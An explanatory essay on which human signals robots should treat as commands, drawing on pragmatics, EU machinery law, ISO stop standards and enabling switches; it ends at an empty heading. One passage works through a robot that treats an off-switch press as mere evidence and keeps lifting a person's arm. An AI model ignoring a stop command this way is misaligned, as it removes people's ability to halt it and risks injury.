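# Which human signals count as commands for robots and embodied assistants

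## Commands, cues and symptoms

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work, talk and share space. One practical problem in the field is deciding which human signals a robot must obey, which it should use only to interpret its instructions, and which it should disregard. A person can direct a robot with a spoken sentence or a button, but people near a robot also point, glance, lean, push, frown and flinch, and cameras, microphones and force sensors can detect all of this.

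Suppose a care robot is slowly raising the arm of a person with a stiff shoulder as part of a stretching exercise, and the person says, "Keep going." As the arm passes shoulder height, the person winces, looks away and grips the robot's forearm with the free hand. The robot now has to respond to one sentence and three behaviours that do not clearly agree.

Two questions help sort these signals: did the person mean the signal to tell the robot something, and did they mean it to make the robot act? The answer to both is yes for "keep going" and normally no for the wince. The face tightened because the shoulder hurt, and it would have done so even if a rope and pulley had been doing the lifting. Both answers are probably no for the look away too, although its cause is less clear (embarrassment, boredom, a clock on the wall). The grip is hard to classify because the same hand on the same forearm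 could fit any combination of answers.

| What the person is doing by gripping | Meaning to tell the robot something? | Meaning to make the robot act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bracing against the pain, without thinking | No | No |
| Squeezing to let the robot know that it hurts | Yes | No |
| Squeezing to get the robot to stop | Yes | Yes |
| Holding the robot's arm back by force | No | Yes |

A *command* is a signal that a person gives to make the robot do or stop something, and that the robot must act on. A command given in words or through a purpose-built control device is an *explicit instruction*. A *cue* is behaviour that shows the robot what a person wants or is about to do, whether or not the person intends it to. A *symptom* is an involuntary bodily sign, such as a flinch or a grimace, that reveals the person's state. Cues and symptoms together are *implicit signals*.

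### Spots, bells and policemen

The first of the two questions has a long history in philosophy. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) compared "Those spots mean measles" with "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full." The spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but the rings mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted the passengers and it isn't. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice called the spots' kind of meaning natural and the rings' kind non-natural.

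The wince is a symptom, like the spots, and "keep going" is a deliberate message, like the bell, so a robot can be wrong about them in different ways. If a cold draught caused the wince, it never meant pain, and a robot that took it for pain misread it. The robot can understand "keep going" perfectly and still be misled about how the person feels, because the person may be hiding pain. Wharton's *Pragmatics and Non-Verbal Communication* gives a similar example. Jack, yawning and very pale, insists that he is a little tired but OK, but his appearance accidentally reveals that he is worse than he wants people to believe. Wharton contrasts him with Lily, who frowns and gestures furiously while telling Jack that he is late, and whose frown is part of what she openly communicates.

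In Grice's final account of non-natural meaning, a person means something by an act if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience, intend the audience to recognise that intention, and intend the recognition to help produce the belief. He began with only the first condition, but a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene meets it without telling the detective anything. Grice therefore added the second condition. A child who feels faint can meet both by openly letting its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will draw her own conclusions, but the pallor alone is enough to convince her. The third condition excludes this case. It also separates a photograph of a man being too familiar with someone's wife, which will persuade the husband even if he finds it by accident, from a drawing of the same scene, which persuades him only if he thinks the artist is informing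 him and not doodling.

The same test works for attempts to make someone act. Grice imagines getting a greedy visitor to leave by throwing a pound note out of the window. The visitor goes, but the host has not meant anything by the throw, because the plan does not depend on the visitor recognizing the host's intention. Pointing at the door or giving him "a little push" would mean something, because the host would be relying on that recognition. Similarly, a policeman who stops a car by waving means something by the wave, while one who just stands in its way does not. This accounts for the last two rows of the table. The person who squeezes to get the robot to stop is like the policeman who waves, and the person who holds its arm back is like the one who stands in the way, though a force sensor may register much the same pressure from both.

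Grice also required that recognising the intention give the audience a reason to respond, rather than merely cause the response. He wrote about human audiences, but we can apply his analysis to robots without settling whether they act for reasons, because it depends on what the person intends and expects. However, the condition oddly excludes some commands to machines. Pressing a button that cuts power to the motors to halt a robot is plainly a command, but it falls outside Grice's account because the button works without anything recognising the person's intention. Safety engineers have separate rules for such stop devices. Grice's analysis helps identify what a person meant, but it is not enough to determine which signals are commands.

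### Trying to get something done

The second question, about making the robot act, is the subject of Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. Illocutionary acts are the things people do in speaking, such as stating, promising, thanking and ordering. One of Searle's classes is the directive, an attempt by the speaker to get the hearer to do something. The attempt can be as mild as an invitation or as fierce as an order. Searle writes the general form as

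! ↑ W (H does A)

where the exclamation mark stands for the attempt, W for the want that the speaker expresses, and the bracket for the content, which is always that the hearer H does some future action A. The arrow stands for what Searle calls direction of fit. He explains it with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. At the exit the two lists match. If the detective then notices that he has written "bacon" where the man bought pork chops, he can correct the word. The shopper cannot repair the same mismatch by editing his list, because his job was to make the shopping fit the words.

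A robot handles both records, like the detective's list, and instructions, like the shopper's. If it wrongly estimates from a wince that a person is in pain, it should revise the estimate. If the person has told it to stop and its arm is still rising, it has to stop the arm, because revising its records would not correct the error. "That hurts" belongs with the detective's list, at least on its face, and "stop" with the shopper's. A deliberate "ouch" is perhaps closest to the expressives, a class that includes thanking and apologising and to which Searle assigns no direction of fit.

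Some smaller points in Searle's paper bear on the words "keep going". A speaker who gives an order expresses a want even without having it, so the words are still a directive if the person is only being polite to the machine. Searle also remarks that giving permission is not, strictly speaking, trying to get someone to do something. If the robot had just asked "Shall I carry on?", then "keep going" may have been only permission, and a robot that stopped at the wince would not be disobeying anyone. The speaker's position also matters. A general who asks a private to clean the room has probably given an order, but a private who says the same to the general has made a suggestion or a request. Who has the authority to command a robot is a large, separate question.

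### Explicit and implicit communication

Robotics researchers mostly use a simpler pair of terms, explicit and implicit communication. In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) defined explicit communication as deliberate, with the sender aiming to share specific information. They defined implicit communication as conveying information that is inherent in behaviour but that the sender does not deliberately communicate. For example, nodding to answer a question is explicit communication, while a gaze that happens to show where someone's attention lies is implicit.

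They were writing about a robot's signals to people. In their experiment, people taught a humanoid called Leonardo the names of three buttons and then had it switch them on. For one group, the robot's gaze followed the person's pointing hand and it shrugged when confused. For the other, it gave such signals only when the person asked. The task took 101 seconds on average in the first group and 175 in the second, with nine people in each. Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, ran two later experiments, one with a virtual agent and one with a humanoid robot. Adding implicit signals did not significantly change task time, but people found the agents more acceptable, sociable and transparent. The tasks and machines differed between the two studies, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

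Researchers disagree about what makes a signal explicit. Campos and Adorno found that some go by intention alone, while others also require the signal to be unambiguous. Their own definition depends only on whether the receiver can interpret the signal directly or has to infer its meaning. By that standard, a scream of pain could count as explicit even though the person didn't decide to scream. They also point out that facial expressions are hard to classify under the older definitions, because people adjust their faces when they know someone is watching.

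Leonardo's gaze is a strange case of "implicit" communication, because its designers built in the glances to inform people. *Communicative Robot Signals*, by Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), addresses this by separating two properties that older definitions combine. The first is deliberateness, meaning whether a signal is intentional or a by-product of another action. The second is clarity, where an "explicit" signal can be understood without much effort and an "implicit" one needs interpretation. The scheme was designed for robots, but the paper allows that it might also apply to people. It allows for signals that a person intends but that are still implicit, which are common. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, by Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), uses "implicit" for signals that two partners encode in the way they move an object they are carrying together.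 *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, by Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, calls it an oversimplification to equate gaze with "implicit" and speech with "explicit", since "I'm cold" can be a request to close the window. In their study of 36 people, those whose robot could take such indirect requests rated the teamwork as more fluent and trusted the robot's performance more. However, the robot did not interpret the requests itself, since two experimenters controlled its speech and arm, and participants worried about misreadings in real settings.

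Suppose the person in the stretching exercise sighs loudly so that the robot will hear. Lewis, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Strings*, list breath among the behaviours that people typically carry out subconsciously, but they also describe a spectrum from implicit to explicit, and a sigh can fall almost anywhere on it. Grice discussed the same problem using a frown. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, but a deliberate one can be expected to have the same effect only if the onlooker takes it as intended to convey displeasure. *Natural pragmatics and natural codes* argues that Grice's division overlooks natural signs that people show on purpose. Someone who winces involuntarily and then turns so that the robot's camera can see it has begun to communicate with a symptom. The deliberate sigh is likewise meant to tell the robot something, but the sound alone doesn't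 show whether it is also meant to make the robot stop or slow down, or is only a mild reproach.

Whether a raised hand counts as a command depends on what people arranged beforehand. If the person and the robot's operator agreed before the exercise that a raised hand means stop, it is an explicit instruction, like the bus bell or the word "stop". Without that agreement, it could be a stretch or a greeting. *Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026), which tested a robot that responds to nonverbal behaviour, reports a similar overlap, where the same approach, wave or point could call for a greeting or for an invitation to engage. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) call the nonverbal signals they studied implicit because they did not prime people to react to the robot in specific ways. They note that other researchers treat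 some of the same signals as explicit feedback. There is also no settled vocabulary, and HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, a survey from a standards working group, asks experts to help develop standard terms for touch, gaze, pointing, gesture and tone of voice.

### Two senses of "counts as a command"

Using "counts as a command" for two different claims causes much confusion. In a descriptive sense, a signal counts as a command if the person meant it as one. In a normative sense, it counts if the robot must act on it, which depends on rules and duties that the person may know nothing about. A command proper counts in both senses.

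Whether a signal is a command and whether the robot should act on it are separate questions. A visitor who calls "Higher!" from the doorway is giving a command, but perhaps the robot should not obey it. If the physiotherapist who set up the exercise has set a rule that the robot must stop raising the arm at the first sign of pain, the robot must stop when the person winces, even though the wince is not a command.

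The philosophy paper *Giving Practical Reasons* starts with someone asking you to read a mediocre draft on a topic you don't care about. You had no reason to read it, and the request gave you one. The paper calls this robust reason-giving and distinguishes it from two weaker kinds. In epistemic reason-giving, someone learns of a reason that already existed. In triggering reason-giving, a change in the facts makes an existing reason apply. A wince can give a reason in either of the weaker ways. It can reveal pain, which was already a reason to stop, or it can trigger the physiotherapist's rule.

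In practice, this makes a binding symptom quite different from an order. A person can take back the word "stop" but not a wince, and the reason to respond to a wince lasts as long as the pain does. A wince also lacks the part of Searle's formula that names an action. The robot could halt, slow down or lower the arm, and halting with the arm held high might hurt more than lowering it. Since the person has not chosen among these responses, somebody else has to, usually long before the exercise begins.

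### Override, supplement, ignore, or pause and ask

When an implicit signal arrives alongside an explicit instruction, a robot can treat it in one of four ways. One is to let the signal *override* the instruction. In the stretching exercise, the robot would stop raising the arm when it detects the wince, even though the instruction to "keep going" still stands. Stopping is right if the movement is injuring the shoulder, but if the stretch always hurts a bit and the person has decided to put up with it, the robot has overruled their decision about their own arm.

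The robot can use the signal to *supplement* the instruction. "Keep going" leaves the speed and the final height open, so the robot might respond to the wince and the grip by raising the arm more slowly or stopping at a lower maximum, while still doing what the person asked. But a robot that slows down until the arm no longer moves has overridden the instruction.

The robot can *ignore* the signal and carry on at the same speed to the same height. This is probably correct when the person looks away, unless the robot has another reason to connect the look with the lift. It is much harder to defend when the person winces. The robot could reasonably ignore the glance while responding to the face and the hand.

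Or the robot can *pause and ask*. It halts briefly, keeps the arm supported, and says something like "Does that hurt? Should I go on?" Unlike an override, this leaves the decision to the person, whose answer is a new explicit instruction. The answer may well be "keep going" again, but the person first said it before the arm passed shoulder height and now knows how that feels.

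## Why machine safety rules treat stopping and starting differently

Lawmakers and safety engineers long ago set different rules for human signals that stop a machine and those that start it. A person can stop an industrial robot by pressing a button, opening a gate, walking through a beam of light or letting go of a switch. To start one, somebody normally has to operate a particular control on purpose. If the care robot in the stretching exercise followed the same rules, it could stop when someone winced, but it could not take a smile as permission to start lifting again.

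### Starting and stopping in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its Annex III lists the health and safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine in the EU. The Regulation excludes household appliances covered by separate EU rules for electrical and radio equipment, so it may not cover every home robot.

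Under section 1.2.3 of the annex, a machine may start "only by voluntary actuation of a control device provided for the purpose". The act must be voluntary, so a sleeve that catches on a lever should not start the machine. It must also operate a control device that the manufacturer provided for starting. An encouraging nod is voluntary but operates no such device, unless the manufacturer has supplied a camera and software for reading nods. The same rule applies to restarting after a stoppage, whatever the cause, and to significant changes in operating conditions, which could include a jump in speed.

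The rule has exceptions for actions that create no hazardous situation, so it matters most where a movement could hurt someone. Under these exceptions, a different device may restart the machine or change its operating conditions, and a machine in automatic mode may start, restart or change its operating conditions without anyone's intervention. A warehouse robot can therefore set off on its next task by itself.

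The annex is much more permissive about stopping. Stop controls have priority over start controls (section 1.2.4.1), so if one worker presses start while another presses stop, the machine must stop. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops. The selected operating mode overrides every other mode but never the emergency stop. These provisions let only one person at a time operate the machine, but they let anyone within reach of a stop control halt it. None of the provisions on stopping repeats the condition that the act be voluntary.

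A machine may have to stop even when nobody touches a control. Opening an interlocked gate around a machine must trigger what the annex calls a "stop command", and if part of a protective device is missing or broken, the moving parts must stop or stay still. The person opening the gate may only want to fetch a dropped glove. Strictly speaking, that makes opening the gate a cue rather than a command, but the machine must still act on it.

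A person can trigger an emergency stop with one act, but restarting the machine takes two. Section 1.2.4.3 requires a clearly visible, quickly accessible stop device that works in every operating mode. Engaging it must always trigger a stop, which must hold after the person lets go, until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it with a start control. If the care robot worked this way and the person shouted "stop", then relaxed and breathed out, the robot could not treat the calm as an instruction to continue.

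### What a wrong stop costs

The usual justification for this difference is that the possible mistakes have unequal costs. A false stop wastes time, whereas a missed stop or an unwanted start can crush a hand. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, applied a formula to a worker who watches a robot arm and has to decide whether to hit the stop button. It comes from signal detection theory, which describes how an observer should tell a signal from noise:

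β = ((1 − p) / p) × (a − c) / (d − b)

Here p is the share of robot movements that are dangerous. The values of the possible outcomes are a for letting a safe movement run, b for letting a dangerous one run, c for stopping a safe one and d for stopping a dangerous one, with losses as negative numbers. The result, β, is a threshold, and pressing the button is the better choice only when what the worker sees is at least β times as likely in a dangerous movement as in a safe one.

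In an invented example, one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and an injury is 100,000 times as bad as a needless stop. β is then about 0.01, so the worker should press even when the movement looks almost a hundred times more like a safe one. If an injury were only 100 times as bad, β would be about 10, and the worker should wait for fairly strong evidence of danger. The case for stopping freely therefore depends on needless stops doing little harm and injuries being severe, which is usually true of a robot arm bolted to a factory floor.

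Helander and Karwan cite studies in which people chose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends, which in the first example means pressing too late. They also warn that a worker who feels pressure to keep the line moving, or who expects a penalty for having to restart the robot, may set the threshold too high. Their report proposes experiments to test the model but includes none.

The warning about penalties complicates the rule on restarts, since every extra step needed to restart a robot gives people a reason not to stop it. Manufacturers still insist on a deliberate restart. *Preventive Measures*, guidance from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, forbids automatic resets after a robot stop and warns about staff who clear a fault without finding the cause.

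### What the law requires about gestures and faces

One clause of Annex III, section 1.1.6(g), does mention gestures and facial expressions. It covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, which includes robots that learn. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such machinery to respond "adequately and appropriately" to people, for example in words or "non-verbally through gestures, facial expressions or body movement". The machinery must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

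The quoted words most naturally mean that the robot should respond by speaking, gesturing or moving its body, for example by drawing back its arm when someone steps close. They could also mean, more loosely, that the robot should respond to people's own gestures and facial expressions, and it can hardly respond appropriately to people without registering some of what they do. Neither reading makes a wave or a wince a command.

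The clause also appears in a list of ergonomic principles, alongside enough room to move and a work rate not set by the machine. Manufacturers must take these principles into account to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. The requirements for starting and stopping come later, under control systems, and do not mention gestures or faces. It is doubtful whether a person whose arm a robot is lifting counts as an operator, which the annex defines as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. That person is more clearly an "exposed person", meaning anyone in the danger zone. The Regulation also does not define "adequately" or "appropriately". A manufacturer might struggle to show compliance if its care robot disregarded all non-verbal behaviour. A robot that paused and asked when the person winced would probably comply, and perhaps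 so would one that only slowed down.

When people have to work on a machine with a guard open or a protective device switched off, Section 1.2.5 also requires a control mode that prevents "voluntary or involuntary action" on the machine's sensors from running any hazardous function. For example, a robot arm must not start moving because a technician reaches past a camera or deliberately waves at it. Dangerous functions may run only while the technician keeps operating a control. If the manufacturer cannot meet these conditions, the annex requires other measures to make the area safe.

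### Normal, protective and emergency stops

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robots, lists normal, protective and emergency stops as separate functions. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), which covers complete robot installations, lists the same three and compares them in an annex.

A normal stop is the routine way to end work. The machine's safeguards trigger a protective stop, while a person triggers an emergency stop by hitting a dedicated device to avert danger. In an older manual for its IRC5 robot controller, ABB reserves the safety stop inputs for devices such as cell doors and light curtains, and directs staff to use a normal program stop for everything else. The manual also distinguishes a controlled stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot comes to rest on its programmed path, from an uncontrolled stop,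 which disconnects the power at once.

| Stop | What sets it off | Does the person have to mean it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal stop | Someone uses the ordinary stop control | Yes |
| Protective stop | A safeguard detects an open door or a body in a light beam | No |
| Emergency stop | Someone hits the emergency stop device | People usually do, but an accidental press works too |
| Stop through an enabling device | Someone lets go of the switch or squeezes it hard | No |

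If the care robot halted because its camera detected a wince, that would be closest to a protective stop, since the robot's own sensors would trigger it whether or not the person meant anything by the wince. A shout of "stop" is harder to classify because the person means it, and may be trying to avert danger, but has not used a dedicated device.

ISO 10218 would not cover the care robot, because it applies to workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robots are working adults. The published standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. Its replacement will apply to service robots in general, and ISO says it includes requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026. The draft excludes medical applications,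 so it might not cover a robot that stretches a stiff shoulder on a physiotherapist's orders.

### The three-position enabling device

Technicians who teach a robot its movements often stand within its reach, where a fence cannot protect them. They hold an enabling device, a switch that must be held in a certain position for the robot to move. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, defines it as an additional control that works together with a start control. Holding the switch permits movement but must never start it.

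Older enabling switches had two positions, on and off. *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, a paper by Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues from the Japanese switchmaker IDEC, compares how two-position and three-position switches behave when a robot suddenly threatens the person holding one. If the startled technician lets go, either switch turns off and the robot stops. If the technician clenches, the two-position switch stays on and the robot keeps moving. The three-position switch is on only in its middle position, and squeezing past that turns it off, so clenching stops the robot too. The switch passes back through the middle as the hand relaxes, but the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 does not allow this to re-enable the robot.

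Teaching a robot can take all day, so the middle position has to be easy to hold. In IDEC's switches it takes about 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams. Squeezing harder, into the off position beyond it, takes about 15 newtons in the company's 1997 design and about 25 in the later one. People's hands tighten and loosen when they concentrate, so with a small gap between these forces the robot would keep stopping for no reason. Both switches have about a millimetre of slack so that a slightly looser grip does not interrupt the work.

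A switch that trips at 25 newtons interrupts technicians with fewer false stops than one that trips at 15, but a startled person with a weak grip may not squeeze hard enough to stop the machine. Miyauchi and colleagues do not report how hard startled people squeeze.

Apart from general research on startle, there is little published evidence that people let go or clench when alarmed. The American robot standard ANSI/RIA R15.06 of 1999 required three-position devices on new robots, and a note in it refers to tests in which people in an emergency either released an object or gripped it hard. As Miyauchi and colleagues quote the note, it does not identify the tests. Miyauchi and colleagues also mention checks at Japan's Research Institute of Industrial Safety, without figures, and thank a researcher there named Sugimoto. They may be referring to a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, described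 by Helander and Karwan, in which eleven people pressed a button to make a robot arm rise and it came towards them instead. On average, they released the button 0.53 seconds after the arm began to move. Helander and Karwan's description gives no count of people who clenched, so this experiment cannot be the whole basis of the American note and may be unrelated to it.

The switch does not stop the robot if the person has a third reaction, freezing with an unchanged grip, because that holds the switch in the middle position. None of these documents indicates how often that happens.

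Even so, the enabling device is a useful precedent because it gives a symptom the effect of a command. A technician who clenches it in fright is not trying to tell the robot anything, but a hard enough squeeze stops the robot whatever the reason. Nobody has to interpret the squeeze, whereas the robot in the stretching exercise had to work out which of several things the grip on its forearm meant. If the squeeze meant nothing, the technician can restart the robot in a moment.

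### How quickly people stop a robot

Helander and Karwan divided a worker's response into noticing the robot's movement, deciding what to do and moving the hand. In their model, the robot hits the worker if these steps together take longer than its arm takes to reach the worker, or if the worker wrongly decides that the movement is safe.

*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), a study at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), measured the hand movement to the stop button by itself. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 each held a mock teach pendant, the portable unit technicians use to program a robot, and kept three fingers on a touch pad while watching an industrial robot repeat a task. When the arm moved erratically, they had to lift their fingers and hit the emergency stop. Each man made 60 stops, three for each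 combination of ten button positions and two button diameters.

The men were quickest to reach a one-inch button on the front of the pendant, averaging 0.110 to 0.121 seconds depending on its position. They took 0.163 to 0.169 seconds to reach a half-inch button on the left side or the top. The larger button was faster in all ten positions, by 0.002 to 0.017 seconds. Collins thought the front was quicker because the hand did not have to change direction, and recommended putting the emergency stop on the same face as the other keys.

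These time differences correspond to small distances. The 1986 American standard limited robots in slow mode to 25 centimetres per second, and at that speed an arm travels about 1.5 centimetres in the 0.06 seconds between the best and the worst layout. The timer also started only when the fingers left the pad, so the results exclude the time spent noticing a fault and deciding to act. The men had practised twenty stops, knew that faults were coming and stood behind a plywood barrier. A distracted worker would probably take much longer.

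Sugimoto's experiment measured something closer to the full response, although participants only had to let go of a button. Japanese safety guidance allowed for slow responders by adding two standard deviations to the average of 0.53 seconds, which gives 1.42 seconds. At the guidance's recommended teaching speed of 14 centimetres per second, the arm covers 19.8 centimetres in that time. At 25 centimetres per second, a limit Helander and Karwan called "clearly arbitrary", it would cover about 35 centimetres.

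A spoken "stop" would add the time needed to say the word and for software to recognise it. Such delays are a good reason to rely first on safeguards that need no human decision, and Annex III accordingly requires emergency stops to back up other protective measures, not replace them.

### Could a gesture or voice recogniser be a safety function?

The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The definition does not require a button, and the Regulation's list of safety components includes software that ensures safety functions and, as a separate item, components that do so through machine learning. A camera system that stops a robot when someone raises a hand could therefore, in principle, qualify as a safety component.

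A safety component that learns must be assessed by an independent body before it goes on sale. The machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. The manufacturer must also prevent any change to the settings that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. A recogniser that adapts to the way one person waves would therefore need firm limits on how far it could adapt.

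A recogniser fits the rules for emergency stops badly. The annex calls for a visible device that stays engaged until someone releases it. Software could keep a shouted "stop" in effect until someone cancelled it, but a visitor looking for a way to halt the robot would still see nothing to press. Crane operators stop for an agreed hand signal, but in that case a trained person interprets the signal rather than software.

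Reliability is a bigger obstacle. Safety engineers grade the control systems behind safety functions by performance level, from a to e, under ISO 13849-1. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is a fault that leaves the function unable to do its job, such as relay contacts welded together. Level a, the lowest, requires a probability below 1 in 10,000, level d below 1 in a million and level e below 1 in 10 million. ISO 10218-2 has one annex on the performance that safety functions need and another with an example of how to work out the required level.

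Developers of gesture and speech recognisers normally report a different quantity, the share of signals that the recogniser misses. Imagine one that misses 1 shout of "stop" in 100 but runs on electronics that never break down. Its rate of equipment failure per hour is zero, yet it will still miss one shout in every hundred. To compare the two measures at all, an engineer has to know how often people shout:

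missed stops per hour = stop signals per hour × share of signals missed

If people shout "stop" at the robot once every ten hours, this recogniser will miss one stop in every 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times the upper limit for level d. To meet that limit of one missed stop in a million hours, it could miss at most 1 shout in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 shouts in a row without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that it was that good. If people shouted only once in 1,000 hours, it could miss 1 shout in 1,000 and still meet the limit.

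Even after this conversion, the result is not a performance level, which is about faults in equipment. When a relay fails, no press of the button works until someone repairs it, whereas a recogniser may miss one shout and catch the next. It may also miss every shout from a person with slurred speech, which would not show up in an average over many speakers. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has a per-demand measure for rarely used functions, but it too is about equipment faults. False stops, though, are easy to count by the hour, because a microphone picks up sound all day whether or not anybody is talking to the robot.

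For now, the most defensible use of a recogniser is as an extra way to stop a robot that already has a suitable button and safeguards. If it misses a signal, people are as protected as they would be without it, provided they have not come to rely on it instead of the button. This argument does not work for a recogniser that starts dangerous movements, because a voice on the television saying "go on" could set off the arm.

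### When stopping is dangerous

Annex III does not always assume that a stopped machine is safe. An emergency stop must work without creating additional risks, and it may trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. A machine does not need an emergency stop if having one would not reduce the risk. The annex also requires control systems to keep a machine from dropping what it is holding.

Cutting power usually makes a stationary robot arm safe, but a humanoid that loses power while walking may fall over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, a trade article, warns that a falling 150-pound (68-kilogram) machine could do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, a manual for a legged robot, cautions that the emergency stop cuts power to all the motors without locking the legs, so the robot can still slide on slopes, stairs or slippery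 floors. The manual reserves the button for real emergencies because repeated unnecessary use can add risk. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a design in which the drive motors stop but maintain their torque so that the robot does not slide. A bystander who hits an emergency stop may not know whether the robot will fall, slide or stay in place.

In Helander and Karwan's formula, c is the value of stopping a safe movement. A dangerous stop makes c much worse, which raises the threshold β. If a humanoid is carrying a box down a staircase, a false stop could injure anyone below, so the robot should need stronger evidence before it cuts power. It does not need stronger evidence to slow down or set both feet on a step, if it can do so without falling.

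Standards for such machines are still incomplete. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, reported that most robot standards assume fixed or statically stable machines. A guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2025) lists ISO 13482 as covering humanoids only outside industry. According to the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, ISO had rules for factory robots and driverless trucks but none for industrial robots that balance. The draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power", but excludes robots in homes and rehabilitation. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under consultation, and a second part, on complete applications, was to follow.

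Stopping a robot that is holding a person can be dangerous even if the robot keeps its balance. Suppose a robot is carrying someone from a bed to a chair, and the person cries "stop!" halfway there. If the robot cuts its power, it may drop them. If it freezes, it leaves them hanging, possibly in pain. If it continues to the chair, it disobeys the command.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, discusses industrial robots, but much of the advice applies to other robots too. Stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, and withdrawing a robot's authority to act is different from reporting a fault or a hazard. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers approve in advance how a robot may exit a task, then test it by withdrawing its authorisation at random points and comparing its behaviour with the plan.

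Before a robot lifts someone, somebody would have to decide what "stop" means at each stage of the lift (hold still, lower slowly or go back to the bed) and tell the person being lifted. In every case, the robot must obey the command by abandoning the trip to the chair at once. It will often be sensible to hold still briefly first, with the person's body well supported, so that they have time to say "put me down" or "back to bed". The emergency stop button needs a separate plan, because whoever presses it may be across the room and unable to see how the robot is holding the person.

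## Treating a signal as evidence instead of an order

An emergency stop button works the same way no matter who presses it or why. Many researchers who study how robots learn instead start from the idea that a robot's task is to do what people want, and that everything people do, including giving orders, is evidence of what they want. On this view, the care robot should handle "keep going", the grip on its forearm and a press of the stop button in the same way, by estimating how likely the person would be to do each if they wanted the stretch to continue, and how likely if they didn't.

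### One formula for orders, pushes and off switches

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, wrote this idea as a formula. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, C, by a person who tends to pick options that make the robot behave well. The reward, r, measures how good each possible course of robot behaviour is for the person. The robot does not know r and has to estimate it. The probability that the person chooses option c* is

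P(c* | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in C. The function ψ, called the grounding, turns each option into the robot behaviour it stands for, because a word or a button press has no reward of its own. If an option fits several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The number β, which has nothing to do with Helander and Karwan's threshold, measures how reliably the person picks the better options. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best. The robot then updates its estimate of r by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to rewards that would have made the person's choice likely.

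| Signal | What the person could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken order | Any instruction that suits the task | All behaviour that fits the words, each course equally likely |
| Push on the arm | A push of any size in any direction | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Staying still from now on, or carrying on as planned |

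To interpret a signal, the robot therefore needs to know what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves complies, but someone who wanted it to stay put would have said so. Similarly, if the person in the stretching exercise says "slower", they probably don't want the robot to stop, because they could have said "stop" just as easily.

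This approach differs sharply from a safety engineer's when the signal is the off switch. Suppose that stopping is 2 units better than continuing if the lift is harming the shoulder, and 2 units worse if the lift is helping. With β = 1, the person presses the switch with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. If the robot initially put the chance of harm at 10 per cent, the press raises that estimate to about 45 per cent. Continuing still looks slightly better on average, so a robot that treated the press purely as evidence would keep lifting. With β = 2, the press raises the estimate to about 86 per cent and the robot stops. Whether the off switch works depends on how reliable the robot takes the person to be.

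The robot can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities if the signals are independent once r is known, but often they aren't. If a door slams and the person gasps, winces and grips the robot's arm, multiplying would count the same fright three times.

A wince fits the formula poorly because nobody chooses it from a set of options. Jeon and colleagues accept that the formula will not cover every signal. They discuss information that people "leak" without meaning to, as when someone shoves a robot away or switches it off in a panic, but those people are still doing one thing rather than another. For a wince, engineers can instead measure how often people wince when they are in pain and when they are not, which is roughly what robots that read faces have to rely on. Bayes' rule works the same way with those figures.

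### The case against blind obedience

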